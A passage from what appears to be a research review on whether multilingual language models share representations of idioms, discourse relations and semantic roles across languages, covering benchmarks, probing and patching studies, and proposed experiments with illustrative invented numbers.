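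|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.9% | 28.5% | 6.0% | 2.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning on | 54.1% | 37.8% | 6.5% | 1.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43.4% | 46.4% | 7.8% | 2.4% |
| Qwen3 8B, reasoning on | 31.4% | 52.5% | 12.8% | 3.3% |
| Ministral 8B | 27.8% | 36.6% | 20.6% | 15.1% |

These models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may well score higher, but the pattern of errors is more informative than the scores. Except for Ministral, which did little better than guessing, the models rarely chose the opposite meaning but often chose the literal translation. When Qwen3 8B reasoned before choosing an English idiom, it chose related words and opposites less often, but its literal choices rose from 31.0% to 41.5%.

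A literal choice doesn't always mean that the model missed the figurative meaning. "Kill without blinking an eye" conveys ruthlessness well to an English speaker, perhaps better than the rare "fish-blooded". Some distractors were also faulty. Ye and colleagues inspected 200 questions and found that 18.5% contained at least one option that was not of the intended type.

#### What happens when the model gets the meaning

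Ye and colleagues also had models write the equivalent idiom themselves, either from the source idiom alone or with its English gloss. For seven model settings, the gloss raised an automatic score by 3.7 to 8.3 percentage points. Even with the gloss, the best setting reached only 29.6%. An answer scores as correct only if its vector is close enough to that of one reference idiom, so a good alternative can be marked wrong.

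Two people therefore judged a sample of answers from Qwen3 8B, with 189 usable answers in each condition:

| Answer | Without gloss | With gloss |
|---|---|---|
| Correct idiom | 53 (28%) | 123 (65%) |
| Literal translation that misses the meaning | 60 (32%) | 6 (3%) |
| Right meaning, but not an idiom | 40 (21%) | 30 (16%) |
| Wrong meaning, not literal | 36 (19%) | 30 (16%) |

Supplying the source idiom's meaning nearly eliminated literal errors and more than doubled the number of correct idioms. So the model could often produce a suitable idiom but had failed to work out what the source idiom meant. About a third of the answers were still wrong when the meaning was supplied, so finding the right idiom in the target language is a separate difficulty.

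### Knowing an idiom in its own language

A model can't transfer an idiom's meaning to another language if it never learned that meaning. *Memorization or Reasoning?* tests whether models know what idioms mean, using MIDAS, a collection of 64,660 idioms in English, German, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Turkish. Each question lists an idiom's correct meaning alongside four wrong ones, two similar to the idiom's wording and two similar to its meaning. The model has to answer correctly three times, with the options reordered each time.

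GPT-4o scored 91% in English and Chinese and 88% in German, but only 72–73% in Korean, Arabic and Turkish. In all six languages, all four models scored higher on idioms they had memorised than on those they had not, by 3.8 to 15.8 points. The researchers tested memorisation by asking each model for the idiom's last word.

These results fit the idea that a model learns idioms largely from text in their own language. They do not prove it, because the idioms differ between languages and some sets may be harder. An idiom whose last word a model can supply is also likely to be common, so the model will have seen it more often in contexts that reveal its meaning.

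Torunoğlu-Selamet and colleagues' collection is better suited to comparing languages because its idioms correspond across them. So far they have only tested EVA-CLIP-18B, which matches text to images and is not a language model. It ranked five pictures for each idiom, including one of the literal meaning and one of the figurative meaning. In English, it put the literal picture first for 90% of idioms and the figurative one for 6%. Ranking the literal picture first isn't really an error, since the idioms came without context.

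In Turkish, the model ranked the literal picture first for 23% of idioms and the figurative one first for 14%. The total, 37%, is slightly below the 40% that random ranking would give, so the model may have understood little of the Turkish. The test therefore can't show whether understanding an idiom in one language helps the model with its equivalent in another.

*IdiomX* (Sharara and Abi Akl, 2026) presents a larger collection, with English, Arabic and French meanings for more than 12,000 idioms and a task of finding English idioms for Arabic sentences. But GPT-4-class models wrote the example sentences, labels and meanings, and even invented some of the idioms. The generated sentences also seem to contain words that give away the labels, since a simple classifier that only weighs which words occur in a sentence could tell figurative from literal examples with 86.5% accuracy. These data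 are too weak to help settle whether languages share figurative meanings.

### Inside older translation models

*Can Transformer be Too Compositional?*, a 2022 study, provides some of the earliest evidence about what happens inside a model. It examines seven models that translate from English into Dutch, German, Swedish, Danish, French, Italian or Spanish. Each has an encoder, which reads the English sentence, and a decoder, which writes the translation. The decoder gets information about the English sentence through cross-attention, which works like ordinary attention but is applied to the encoder's states.

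The researchers had the models translate about 37,000 sentences containing 1,482 idioms. They labelled a translation "word for word" if it contained a literal equivalent of one of the idiom's main words, and a paraphrase if it didn't. By this measure, the models translated 76–82% of figurative uses word for word.

Some of those translations are correct. "Mercato nero" would count as a word-for-word translation of "black market", but it is also the right Italian idiom. The label is most useful for idioms that use different images in the two languages, but the study doesn't separate these from the rest. A translation counted as a paraphrase can also be wrong, because the researchers checked only whether it avoided the literal words.

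When the models paraphrased a figurative idiom, the encoder processed it more as a unit than when they translated a literal phrase word for word. The idiom's words attended more closely to one another, the states at its nouns changed more from layer to layer, and blocking attention to one of these nouns affected the rest of the idiom more.

When the decoder generated the word corresponding to the idiom's noun, it also attended less to that noun and more to the marker at the end of the English sentence. The researchers suggest that the decoder uses little of the source at this point and produces the paraphrase largely from what it has learned about the target language.

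To test whether the encoder's states affect the choice of translation, the researchers looked for directions in those states that distinguish idioms the model will paraphrase from those it will translate word for word. They deleted these directions and had the model retranslate the idioms it had paraphrased. Between 27% and 40% of the translations, depending on the language, became word for word. For example, the Dutch model had correctly translated "we don't see eye to eye" as "we disagree", but now wrote the Dutch for "we see no eye against eye".

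However, deleting directions related to word frequency had nearly the same effect (27–34%). Paraphrases seem fragile, and many kinds of damage may make a model revert to the literal words. The result is therefore only weak evidence that the models have a signal specific to figurative meaning.

These results don't directly test whether languages share idiom representations, because all seven models translate only from English, each into one other language. Such a model could store a link from an English idiom to a Dutch phrase without any language-independent meaning in between.

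### A shared push towards idioms

The closest recent evidence from multilingual language models comes from Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation*. For each of six languages, they made a steering vector for idioms by subtracting the average internal state for literal image captions from the average for sentences with idioms. They then asked four models to continue a plain caption in another language and added the vector to the states at the prompt's tokens.

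The average proportion of continuations containing an idiom rose from 5.8% to 11.4%. The proportion increased significantly in 72 of 120 combinations of model, source language and target language, and decreased significantly in none. In one example, a vector from Spanish idioms led Llama 3.1 8B to write, in English, that a young baseball player "grinned from ear to ear".

To isolate what the languages have in common, Liu and colleagues split each language's vector v into two parts. If m is the average direction for the other languages, rescaled to length 1, then what remains of v is

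r = v − (v · m) m,

which is perpendicular to m. They rescaled r as well and steered with m and r separately. Averaged over idioms, metaphors, irony and sarcasm, m did at least as well as the language's own vector in 15 of 24 combinations of model and language. The remainder r did worse than the full vector in all 24. Much of what makes these vectors work is evidently common to several languages.

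But like the vectors from the translation heads, this one is the same for every prompt, so it can't contain the meaning of a particular idiom. It may not be specific to idioms either. In a check on English and Chinese, vectors averaged from the other figurative categories also increased the proportion of figurative text. And since captions and idiomatic sentences differ in style and subject, the vector might partly encode a livelier style than that of captions.

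### The case for a shared figurative meaning

Models may retrieve an idiom's meaning early enough to represent it in a form shared across languages. In the English experiments, the figurative reading appeared in roughly the first quarter of the layers, whereas representations of words and sentences in different languages were usually most alike in the middle layers. By then, the model could already have replaced the idiom's literal image with the concept DIE, which it could process through the same later stages as the verbs "die" and "mourir". However, these timings come from different models, and early retrieval doesn't guarantee that the meaning takes the shared form.

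Sharing would also avoid storing the same meaning twice. A model must already represent DIE to handle ordinary verbs, so each new idiom would require only a way to recognise its words and a link to an existing concept. This has some support in English, where Oh and colleagues shifted a model's predictions after a literal phrase towards those for "die" by copying activations from the idiom.

The English idiom resembles "die", and "die" resembles "mourir", but these findings don't establish that the idiom resembles "mourir". If both cosines are 0.6, the cosine between the idiom and "mourir" can be anything from −0.28 to 1. What the idiom shares with "die" might be specific to English and separate from what "die" shares with "mourir".

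The experiment with glosses provides more direct support. An English gloss often helped Qwen3 8B find an idiom in another language, so the model can apparently get from a meaning stated in one language to an idiom in another. But the glosses come from Wiktionary, where they appear beside the idioms they define. The model was probably trained on many of those pages, and could have learned to match the text of a gloss to an idiom. Testing the model on reworded glosses, preferably in a language other than English, would show whether it can do more than match text.

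### The case for separate stores

Idioms are fixed forms that a model has to learn one at a time. Knowing that English uses "kick the bucket" to mean "die" doesn't help anyone guess that French uses "casser sa pipe" ("break one's pipe"). The gains from memorisation in MIDAS and the separate matches that Gomes found for English idioms are both consistent with this.

A model could recognise idioms separately in each language and still connect them to one shared meaning. For example, "kick the bucket" and "casser sa pipe" could both lead to the same representation of dying. The model would still need enough English text to learn the first idiom and enough French text to learn the second.

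Models' frequent failures to produce equivalent idioms are more of a problem for the idea of shared meaning. If an idiom activated a meaning shared across languages, a model that knew both idioms should usually be able to translate one into the other. Instead, models often translate literally, as though the separate words were easier to translate than the meaning of the whole. However, the benchmarks don't establish that the model knows both idioms in each pair.

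There is also reason to expect some separation even if the core meaning is shared, because an idiom can have a tone that its paraphrase lacks. For example, "kick the bucket" is flippant in a way that "die" is not. In Ye and colleagues' ratings, about a quarter of the pairs were only partly equivalent. A model might represent DIE in a form shared across languages and the flippancy in a part of the state that depends on the language.

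### Three places where a model can fail

To get from an idiom in one language to its equivalent in another, a model has to retrieve the meaning, hold it in a form that the target language can use, and find the right idiom to express it. If r, s and o are the probabilities of success at each step, given that the earlier ones have succeeded, then

P(correct idiom) = r · s · o.

If a gloss takes care of the first two steps, the results for Qwen3 8B give o ≈ 0.65 and r · s · o ≈ 0.28, so r · s ≈ 0.43. This is equally consistent with a model that retrieves only 43% of the meanings but shares all of those (r = 0.43, s = 1) and one that retrieves every meaning but can use only 43% of them in the other language (r = 1, s = 0.43). The calculation is rough, since a gloss may also help with the last step, but a more accurate one would have the same ambiguity.

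Testing the source idiom in its own language could help to estimate r, but it would not settle the matter, because recognising a meaning among several options is easier than retrieving it unaided. Correct answers are also ambiguous, because a model may have seen two idioms side by side in a bilingual dictionary or language course and learned a direct link between them. It could then succeed without any shared meaning.

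Intervening on the model's states can separate some of these explanations. *Can you map it to English?* (2025) does this for multiple-choice tasks that do not involve idioms. It takes questions that a model answers correctly in English but wrongly in another language, then copies states from the English run into the failing one, layer by layer. If the answer becomes correct, the later layers can use an English state even though the prompt is in another language, which suggests that the model failed to build that state from the original text. But the answer tokens are the same in every language, as with the Belebele questions, so a late state copied from the end of the prompt may carry only the choice of answer.

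This kind of exchange could test whether the figurative meaning itself transfers between idioms that use different images. None of the studies described here includes such a test.

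## Discourse: relations between sentences

Two sentences can mean something together that neither means alone. Most readers of "The dog bit the man. He dropped his shopping" infer that he dropped the shopping because of the bite, although this link is not explicit in the text. The word "because" makes it explicit in "The man dropped his shopping because the dog had bitten him". Linguists call the link a discourse relation and the word that signals it a connective. "But" typically signals a contrast ("The dog bit the man, but he held on to his shopping") and "if" a condition.

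Discourse also includes reference across sentences, as when "he" refers to a man mentioned in the sentence before. Bu, Levine and Zeldes (2025), in *DiscoTrack*, give a less direct example, "I saw a house. The door was red", where the reader must infer that the door belongs to the house. Discourse also covers topic, meaning who or what a text is mainly about, and what a speaker implies, as when someone declines an invitation by saying "I have an early start tomorrow". *Interpretable Cross-Lingual Alignment in Small Language Models* (2026) sets out a design for testing Japanese–English models on indirect refusals like this one, and on sentences with an unstated subject, which are common in Japanese.

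If full sharing extends to discourse, a model should represent the two events in the shopping story, and the causal link between them, the same way whether it reads the story in English or Japanese. Researchers have mostly tested the narrower claim that models encode the type of link similarly across languages.

### Probing for relations in 13 languages

In *Probing LLMs for Multilingual Discourse Generalization Through a Unified Label Set*, Eichin, Liu and colleagues (2025) used 224,281 relations from 26 collections of text in 13 languages. Each example consists of two spans of text and a label for the relation between them. The annotators had used four frameworks, each with its own labels, so Eichin and colleagues first mapped these labels to a common set of 17. For instance, "sequence" in one framework and "temporal asynchronous" in another both became "temporal".

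They then trained probes on 23 open models. Their probes don't use hidden states. They use attention weights, on the reasoning that attention is the only route by which information from one span can reach another. Let a(t, u) be the weight that a given attention head assigns to an earlier token u when it processes token t. For each head, Eichin and colleagues recorded three numbers:

- the largest a(t, u) with both tokens in the first span;
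- the largest a(t, u) with both tokens in the second span;
- the largest a(t, u) with t in the second span and u in the first.

Taking the maximum gives the same number of values regardless of span length. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads yields 3 × 32 × 32 = 3,072 values, and a small neural network predicts the label from them.

For comparison, they trained DisCoDisCo, a purpose-built system that won a competition on this task in 2021.

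| System | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|
| DisCoDisCo, one model for all the data | 47.9% |
| Probe on Llama 3.2 3B | 49.1% |
| Probe on Phi-4 (14.7B) | 51.6% |
| Probe on Qwen2.5 14B | 54.5% |
| Probe on Llama 3.1 70B | 56.1% |
| Probe on Aya 23 35B | 58.2% |
| DisCoDisCo, a separate model for each collection | 65.7% |

The best probe beat the reference system by 10.3 points, which is impressive for a classifier that receives only attention weights. But the reference system was at a disadvantage, since it scored 17.8 points higher when Eichin and colleagues trained it separately on each collection. The task is also easier for a model trained specifically for it. In *DeDisCo at the DISRPT 2025 Shared Task*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2025) averaged 71.3% with a fine-tuned 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, though on a later version of the data with a different set of 17 labels.

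#### From one language to another

Eichin and colleagues studied Aya 23 35B more closely. A probe trained on all 13 languages usually matched or beat one trained only on the test language. It gained 6.9 points for Turkish and about 2 for Farsi, Chinese and French, but lost 3.2 for Thai. Joint training lowered DisCoDisCo's accuracy, so the gains don't simply come from more data. They suggest that at least some of the attention patterns recur across languages.

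A stricter test is to train a probe on one language and test it on another. The probe trained only on English scored 49.0% on Spanish, 48.2% on Portuguese and 45.3% on French. This is the second kind of evidence described at the start, where one probe works across languages, and it's the study's best support for a shared encoding of relations. However, these languages resemble English in punctuation and in where they put connectives. Turkish would be a harder test because, as Ju and colleagues point out, the clause with the connective usually comes before the main clause.

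Eichin and colleagues also trained probes on one layer at a time. Accuracy rose quickly through the early layers and levelled off at about layers 10 to 15. In higher layers, it fell by almost half for Turkish and Thai and by less for Chinese, then partly recovered at the end for all three. It fell by only 5–10% for the European language groups. Eichin and colleagues conclude that languages are best aligned in the middle layers and connect this to the English-leaning concept space that Wendler and colleagues proposed.

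The layer results don't establish that the model represents discourse relations the same way across languages. Apart from one probe trained on all the data, each probe seems to have been specific to a language or a family. If separate Turkish and Thai probes both do well at layer 12, the relation is easy to read there in each language, but the model might encode it quite differently in the two. Training a layer 12 probe on English and testing it on Thai would test alignment more directly.

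#### Easy and hard relations

Contrast ("adversative") and purpose ("enablement") relations were the easiest of the finer classes, with accuracy highest at around layers 10 to 20. "Explanation" and "evaluation" were hard at every layer. The probe often confused "elaboration", the most frequent label, with "explanation" and with "framing", which covers background information. These three relations differ mainly in the writer's purpose. "The shop is closed on Mondays" might add a detail about the shop or explain why nobody has answered the phone.

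Most instances of "comparison", which in this label set covers only similarities, were misclassified as contrast. Some of the original annotators had not distinguished similarities from differences, so this error may be due more to the labels than to the model.

### A relation type without its content

Attention weights show which positions a head attends to, but not what information it copies from them. A probe trained on these weights could therefore detect that two spans contrast even if no state in the model represents what is being contrasted. "The dog bit the man, but he forgave it" and "The soup was cold, but she ate it" have the same label but describe unrelated events. A head that attends from "but" to the previous clause might do so in both sentences and in their translations.

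A shared relation type is thus much weaker than a shared discourse meaning. To represent that the man dropped his shopping because the dog bit him, a model has to bind CAUSE to two particular events, in the right order. The labels don't test this, and the texts mostly don't either, since few are translations of one another. An exception is a small set of TED talks in English, Portuguese and Turkish, with 529 to 577 relations per language, from a collection that *CLaC at DISRPT 2025* (2025) cites as a parallel corpus.

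Even the relation type may be less shared than the accuracies suggest, because the probe could rely on several kinds of surface cue.

The Thai collection contains only relations with an explicit connective. In Aya Expanse 8B, the probe scored 76.4% on this collection, against an average of 53.8% over all the data, although Aya's developers don't list Thai as a supported language. The high score more likely comes from the probe detecting the attention pattern around particular connectives than from the model understanding Thai discourse better than English.

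The maximum of a set of attention weights depends partly on how many weights there are, so it carries some information about a span's length. Ju and colleagues list the relative length of the two spans, the distance between them and their position in the document among the features that engineers give to systems for this task. In Phi-4, one of the models studied, the numbers from within each span gave 41.3% accuracy on their own, compared with 51.9% for all three sets in the same series of tests. Some of that 41.3% may still reflect discourse, because the model's states in the second span already depend on the first. But much of the probe's success doesn't seem to require a direct measure of attention between the spans.

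Some labels are more common than others, and their frequencies differ between collections. The data include Thai news reports and English chats between players of a board game. A probe that could tell such collections apart by style could improve its score just by guessing the most common label in each.

Phi-4's developers advertise it only for English, yet its probe came within 3 points of the one for Qwen2.5 14B, a multilingual model of the same size. Eichin and colleagues take the gap as evidence that multilingual training matters. They may be right, but such a small gap also suggests that the probe can do much of this task without a model that knows the languages well.

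Other methods have a similar problem. *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) looks for sparse autoencoder features that are active in at least four of six languages just before a model gives its answer. Many of the most consistently shared features track the layout of a worked solution. They respond to a full stop or colon between the reasoning and the answer, or to the word that introduces the answer, such as "is" or "ist".

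### Interventions on relations in English

Researchers have moved towards causal methods because they worry that probes can detect information that a model doesn't use, as *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) recounts. The two main causal studies of discourse relations cover only English.

In *Discursive Circuits*, Miao and Kan (2025) gave GPT-2 medium the beginning "Bob is hungry", followed by either "so" or "but", and two possible endings, "he goes to the canteen" and "the canteen is closed". They then looked for the connections inside the model that switch its preference between the endings. About 200 connections, or 0.2% of the total, restored around 90% of the model's normal preference for the right ending, whereas 200 random connections restored almost none. Circuits found with one annotation framework also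 worked on text annotated with two others, though less well for one.

Miao and Kan suggest that the model may have a representation of discourse relations that is shared between ways of labelling English, not between languages. They leave other languages to future work. Some of the effect isn't specific to discourse, since a circuit for an unrelated task, completing a sentence with the right person's name, restored about 50%. They also fine-tuned the model on the discourse task first, so some of the circuitry may be a product of that training.

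Bhattacharyya and Wein (2026), in *For What Reason?*, used larger models and activation patching. They asked Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B to fill the gap in sentences such as:

```
John studied hard, so he was ____ to pass the exam.
John studied hard, yet he was ____ to pass the exam.
```

The answer is "able" in the first sentence and "unable" in the second. It is also "unable" in "She breaks rules, so she was ____ to join the team", so the model can't succeed by linking "so" with "able". Copying activations at the connective from one sentence to the other changed Llama's answer when done in the early to middle layers, but not in later ones. Copying the whole state at the last token of the prompt had little effect in the lower layers and reversed the answer from around layer 15. The relation apparently affects the answer through the activations at the connective at first, and by the middle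 layers the model has moved the information it needs to the end of the prompt.

Neither position necessarily encodes the full relation between studying and passing. The state copied at "so" may encode little more than the word itself, and a late-layer state at the end may encode only "able" or "unable", just as the state in the reading-comprehension test may have encoded only the letter of the answer. The layer numbers are also approximate because there were only 30 test sentences. Still, the connective is an obvious place to try swapping states between languages, for example by copying the state at Spanish "así que" ("so") into an English sentence with "yet".

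### Reference and narrative

There is little evidence on whether models share representations of reference or narrative across languages. The closest studies concern names. *Are Knowledge and Reference in Multilingual Language Models Cross-Lingually Consistent?* (2025) replaces "Paris" in an English sentence about capitals with its Arabic or Tamil name, then checks whether the model recalls the same fact. *Same Entity, Different Script* (2026) examines how a Qwen model identifies whether two names in different scripts, such as those of Marathi and English, refer to the same entity. The model's representations of names it matches reliably and names it doesn't are similar at layer 3 but distinct by layer 8. Patching single layers there had almost no effect, while patching many together had a large one. But matching "Paris" with its Arabic spelling is close to translating a word, whereas resolving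 "he" depends on the rest of the text because the pronoun has no fixed referent.

Models can evidently track what phrases refer to, at least to some extent, in many languages. Bu and colleagues tested GPT-5, released in 2025, on whether two marked phrases refer to the same thing. Given a few examples, it was right 75.4% of the time in English and 72.9% in other languages. When it had to supply a missing connective, it scored only 24.4% in English and 23.2% in other languages. The similar scores across languages are consistent with a shared mechanism, but also with separate mechanisms that work equally well. The texts also differ between languages, which limits how closely the scores can be compared.

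Work on how models track entities suggests that a shared representation of a whole situation may not exist at any one position. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied descriptions in which things are put somewhere, moved and removed. It found that models gather the relevant information at the last token, once the question is known, rather than updating a record of the situation after each step. This supports the spread-out content hypothesis at the level of discourse. If this holds more generally, an experimenter who copies the model's internal state at the end of a Japanese story, before any question, should not expect it to contain who ended up with what.

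Models also need to track which properties belong to which entity. *Vision-Language Models are Fragile Multilingual Associators* (2026) cites earlier work by Feng and Steinhardt, who found that language models mark an entity and its attribute with a common internal tag. In multilingual models that also process images, these links can weaken while accuracy stays near its maximum, so correct answers in two languages don't show that the links are equally strong in both. The tags could also make the results of an exchange between languages misleading. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) finds that models retrieve entities partly by their position in a series, especially near its beginning or end. Translation normally preserves that order, so a tag for "the first entity mentioned" could carry over between languages without any shared meaning.

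Drożdż and Heilbron (2026), in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, report that models with at least 410 million parameters match people at tracking entities in natural stories, but the study measured answers, not internal states. *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space* (2025) does compare languages, using a story of an hour and a half in English, French and Chinese. A rotation could align the word vectors from three models, each trained on one of these languages. A mapping from the English vectors to English listeners' brain activity also worked for French and Chinese listeners. Since the comparison uses word vectors, much of this alignment could come from the same people and objects appearing at the same points in the story, whether or not the models represent the plot.

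## Experiments that would tell the possibilities apart

To test whether languages share more than word meanings, an experiment has to keep the words the same, change only how they combine, and check whether the change carries over from one language to another. The table gives each hypothesis's predictions for such tests, assuming the experimenter has found the right layer.

| Test | Full sharing | Word-level sharing | Spread-out content |
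|---|---|---|---|
| Role reversal, one state copied from another language | Donor's roles take over | Target's roles remain | Target's roles remain |
| Role reversal, one state copied from the same language | Donor's roles take over | Donor's roles take over | Target's roles remain |
| Variance split at the end of the sentence | Roles have a large shared part | Roles have a different form in each language | Roles hardly appear |
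| Idiom exchange, English state defined in German | "To die" | Not "to die" | Not "to die" |
| Idiom exchange, English state defined in English | "To die" | "To die" | Not "to die" |
| Position, only the sentence's last token readable, same language | Roles survive | Roles survive | Roles are lost |
| Role probe tested on a language outside its training | Succeeds | Fails | Fails |
| Role probe tested on the language of its training | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

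Word-level sharing and spread-out content both predict that transferring a state between languages will fail, so only a comparison within one language can separate them. Zhou and colleagues used same-language donors as a ceiling in their experiment with countries, but here those donors are part of the test. Full sharing and word-level sharing make the same predictions within one language, so separating them requires a transfer between languages.

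Full sharing and spread-out content can also produce the same result. If the pieces of a sentence's content are spread across its tokens in a form shared across languages, copying the states of all the tokens should carry the sentence's roles into another language, as full sharing predicts. To distinguish the two, the experimenter has to restrict the model to a single position.

### Role reversal

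Simply adding word vectors loses track of who did what. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, propose that language models avoid this by binding each word to a role before adding. To bind a word vector f to a role vector r, multiply every number in f by every number in r, which gives a grid written f ⊗ r. Suppose that DOG is (1, 0), CAT is (0, 1), CHASER is (1, 0) and CHASED is (0, 1):

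| Event | DOG + CAT | Sum of the two bound pairs |
|---|---|---|
| The dog chases the cat | (1, 1) | a grid with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) |
| The cat chases the dog | (1, 1) | a grid with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0) |

Zhang and McCoy fitted this structure to the state at the full stop in three language models, including OLMo 2 13B. The structure accounted for over 60% of the variation, and probes could recover the subject, verb and object from the same state. However, every sentence had the form "the actor will see the chef", so the subject probe may only have found the first person mentioned.

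When the construction varies, roles are much harder to see. Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, compared English sentences such as these:

- "the lawyer saved the author"
- "the author was saved by the lawyer" (same roles, different construction)
- "the author saved the lawyer" (reversed roles, same construction)

In all four models tested, including Llama 2 7B, the original sentence had a higher cosine similarity with the role-reversed version than with the passive version, whereas people rated the passive version as more similar. Roles therefore seem to account for only a small part of the state, but later layers might still rely on that part, which we can't tell from cosine similarity.

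A patching test should use sentences in which the order of the nouns does not reveal the roles. *ROLECUE* (2026), which tests models that process both images and text, has a suitable design. It describes the same action in German, Turkish, Japanese, English, Korean and Bangla, with either the agent (the one who acts) or the patient (the one acted on) first. In the examples below, the dog always comes first:

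| Language | The dog is the chaser | The dog is the one chased |
|---|---|---|
| English | The dog chases the cat | The dog is chased by the cat |
| German | Der Hund jagt die Katze | Den Hund jagt die Katze |
| Turkish | Köpek kediyi kovalıyor | Köpeği kedi kovalıyor |
| Japanese | Inu ga neko o oikakeru | Inu o neko ga oikakeru |

A model that took the first noun for the agent would get the whole right-hand column wrong.

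#### A worked example

The target prompt could be in Spanish, with a gap that only the roles can fill:

```
El perro persigue al gato. El animal que persigue al otro es el
```

The prompt means "The dog chases the cat. The animal that chases the other is the", and the answer is "perro" ("dog"). From a middle layer onwards, the experimenter replaces the state at the first full stop with an average over German, Turkish, Japanese and Korean sentences, half with the agent first and half with the patient first. If a state recorded only that the dog came first, averaging over both orders would blur out that information. The average excludes the target's own language, as in the averaging test for single words. No question follows the donor sentences, so the copied state cannot simply contain the answer, as it might have done in the reading test with lettered options.

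Let K be the probability of the animal that chases in the Spanish sentence, divided by the total probability of the two animals. The numbers below are invented, to show what each hypothesis might look like:

| Donor | Full sharing | Word-level sharing | Spread-out content |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Same meaning, average of four languages | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| Roles reversed, average of four languages | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.88 |
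| Unrelated ("the nurse thanks the farmer"), average of four languages | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.87 |
| Roles reversed, Spanish | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.88 |

The most informative figure is the gap between the same-meaning and role-reversed donors. It is 0.66 under full sharing, 0.02 under word-level sharing and 0.01 under spread-out content. Both donors contain the same animals and verb, in the same languages, so shared words cannot produce the gap.

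In the middle column, the donor with reversed roles causes a fall from 0.90 to 0.70 because the foreign state damages the Spanish one. The same-meaning donor causes nearly the same fall, and the unrelated donor causes a slightly larger one. Without those two donors, an experimenter could easily mistake the damage for a partial transfer of the reversed roles. The last row shows that under word-level sharing the full stop does hold the roles, though only in a Spanish form.

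Dogs chase cats more often than cats chase dogs, so the model could also guess which animal is chasing the other. Averaging over Spanish sentences in both directions would cancel most of this bias. Using pairs such as a lawyer and an author, either of whom might save the other, would reduce it further.

Zhang and McCoy have already run a patching experiment on English sentences of this type. Their donor prompt was "the linguist will see the student. the student will be seen by the", and the target prompt replaced the linguist with an actor. In OLMo 2, patching worked best at the subject in the early layers and at the last token in the later ones. But the model can complete this prompt with whichever person has appeared only once, without representing who sees whom. A donor prompt that swapped the target's actor and student would have tested whether the model represents these roles.

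### Splitting the variance

A patch can fail for reasons unrelated to sharing, so it helps to know first whether the states contain a shared role signal at all. One way to find out is to split the states into parts. The experimenter collects sentences in several languages (l), with several sets of words (w), and each set in both role arrangements (r), then writes the average state for each combination as

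h(l, w, r) = mean + language(l) + words(w) + structure(r) + interactions.

The language term is the average for that language minus the overall mean, and the terms for words and structure are calculated the same way. An interaction is what the separate terms don't explain. Who chases whom depends on the particular animals, so the roles should appear mainly in the interaction between words and structure. This interaction is the same in every language under full sharing, but under word-level sharing it changes with the language and so becomes part of the three-way interaction between language, words and structure.

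Fixing the words as DOG, CAT and CHASE leaves only language and roles, which makes the arithmetic easier to follow. Suppose that one of the numbers in the state takes these invented values:

| Sentence | Shared code: English | Shared code: Japanese | Separate codes: English | Separate codes: Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The dog chases the cat | 12 | 16 | 12 | 12 |
| The cat chases the dog | 8 | 12 | 8 | 16 |

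The parts come out as follows:

| Part | Shared code | Separate codes |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 12 | 12 |
| Language | −2 for English, +2 for Japanese | −2 for English, +2 for Japanese |
| Roles | +2 for the dog as chaser, −2 for the cat | 0 |
| Language-by-role interaction | 0 | ±2 |

With separate codes, the number still differs by 4 between the two events in both languages, but in opposite directions, so the differences cancel when averaged over languages. A large interaction of this kind would count against full sharing, because the model would need information about the language to determine the roles.

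Separate codes in a real model would more likely be at right angles than exact opposites. Let v(l) be the difference between the states for the two events in language l. The shared proportion of the role signal is then

S = |average of v(l)|² / average of |v(l)|².

S is 1 if all the languages use the same code. It is 1/k for k orthogonal codes of equal length, so two languages with nothing in common would appear to share half of their role signal. With ten such languages, S falls to 0.1, so it is better to test many languages than only English and Japanese.

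#### How large is a large interaction?

Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, applied the same kind of split to words and word classes. For example, it separates what "walk" has in common across its uses from what is specific to "walk" as a verb. They first tested it on small networks trained on an artificial language. In some versions, the effects of word and class simply added up, so there was no interaction to learn. Networks with a non-linear activation function often represented an interaction anyway. At the widest layer, the interaction's median size was only about 0.6% of the representation, but it was statistically distinguishable from zero in 45% of runs, compared with the 5% expected by chance.

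In the six pretrained language models studied, an interaction was always present and grew across layers. A language-by-role interaction greater than zero would therefore be weak evidence of sharing or its absence. A reasonable baseline is the same calculation for single nouns, which models can already exchange between languages. If S were 0.8 for nouns and 0.75 for roles, roles would be shared about as much as nouns. A value near 1/k for roles would suggest separate codes.

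Noise also lowers S, because chance differences between sentences do not repeat across languages. Houghton and colleagues dealt with noise by splitting their observations into two halves, estimating each part separately in both, and taking the dot product of the two estimates. Real effects contribute to the product because they appear in both halves, while independent noise tends to cancel.

Much of a state may be irrelevant to the question. In the models where Holmström and colleagues found that two directions held 98% of the variation, a role signal could be important and still account for well under 2%. Denning and colleagues rescaled each hidden unit by its usual mean and spread before comparing sentences. Doing the same here would also reduce this problem.

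Grammar could also produce a language-by-role interaction. *The Geometry of Multilingual Language Model Representations* (2022) describes directions along which states vary a lot in one language and little in another, perhaps because these directions encode features that only one of the languages uses. German case might have such a direction, since "der Hund" becomes "den Hund" when the dog is the one chased. That direction would add to the interaction even if the model also had a fully shared representation of the event. The split can therefore help choose layers and positions for patching, but it cannot replace patching.

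### Exchanging idioms

This test needs idioms with the same meaning but different images, like "kick the bucket" and "casser sa pipe". The experimenter would copy states from four donors into a prompt in a third language, such as German:

- the English idiom, "he kicked the bucket";
- a literal near-twin, "he kicked the pail";
- a plain paraphrase, "he died";
- the French idiom, "il a cassé sa pipe" ("he broke his pipe").

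The definition prompt that Dumas and colleagues used for single words would work here too, with the copied state replacing the one at the expression to be defined. The combination of results matters more than any single one:

| English idiom | Near-twin | Paraphrase | French idiom | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
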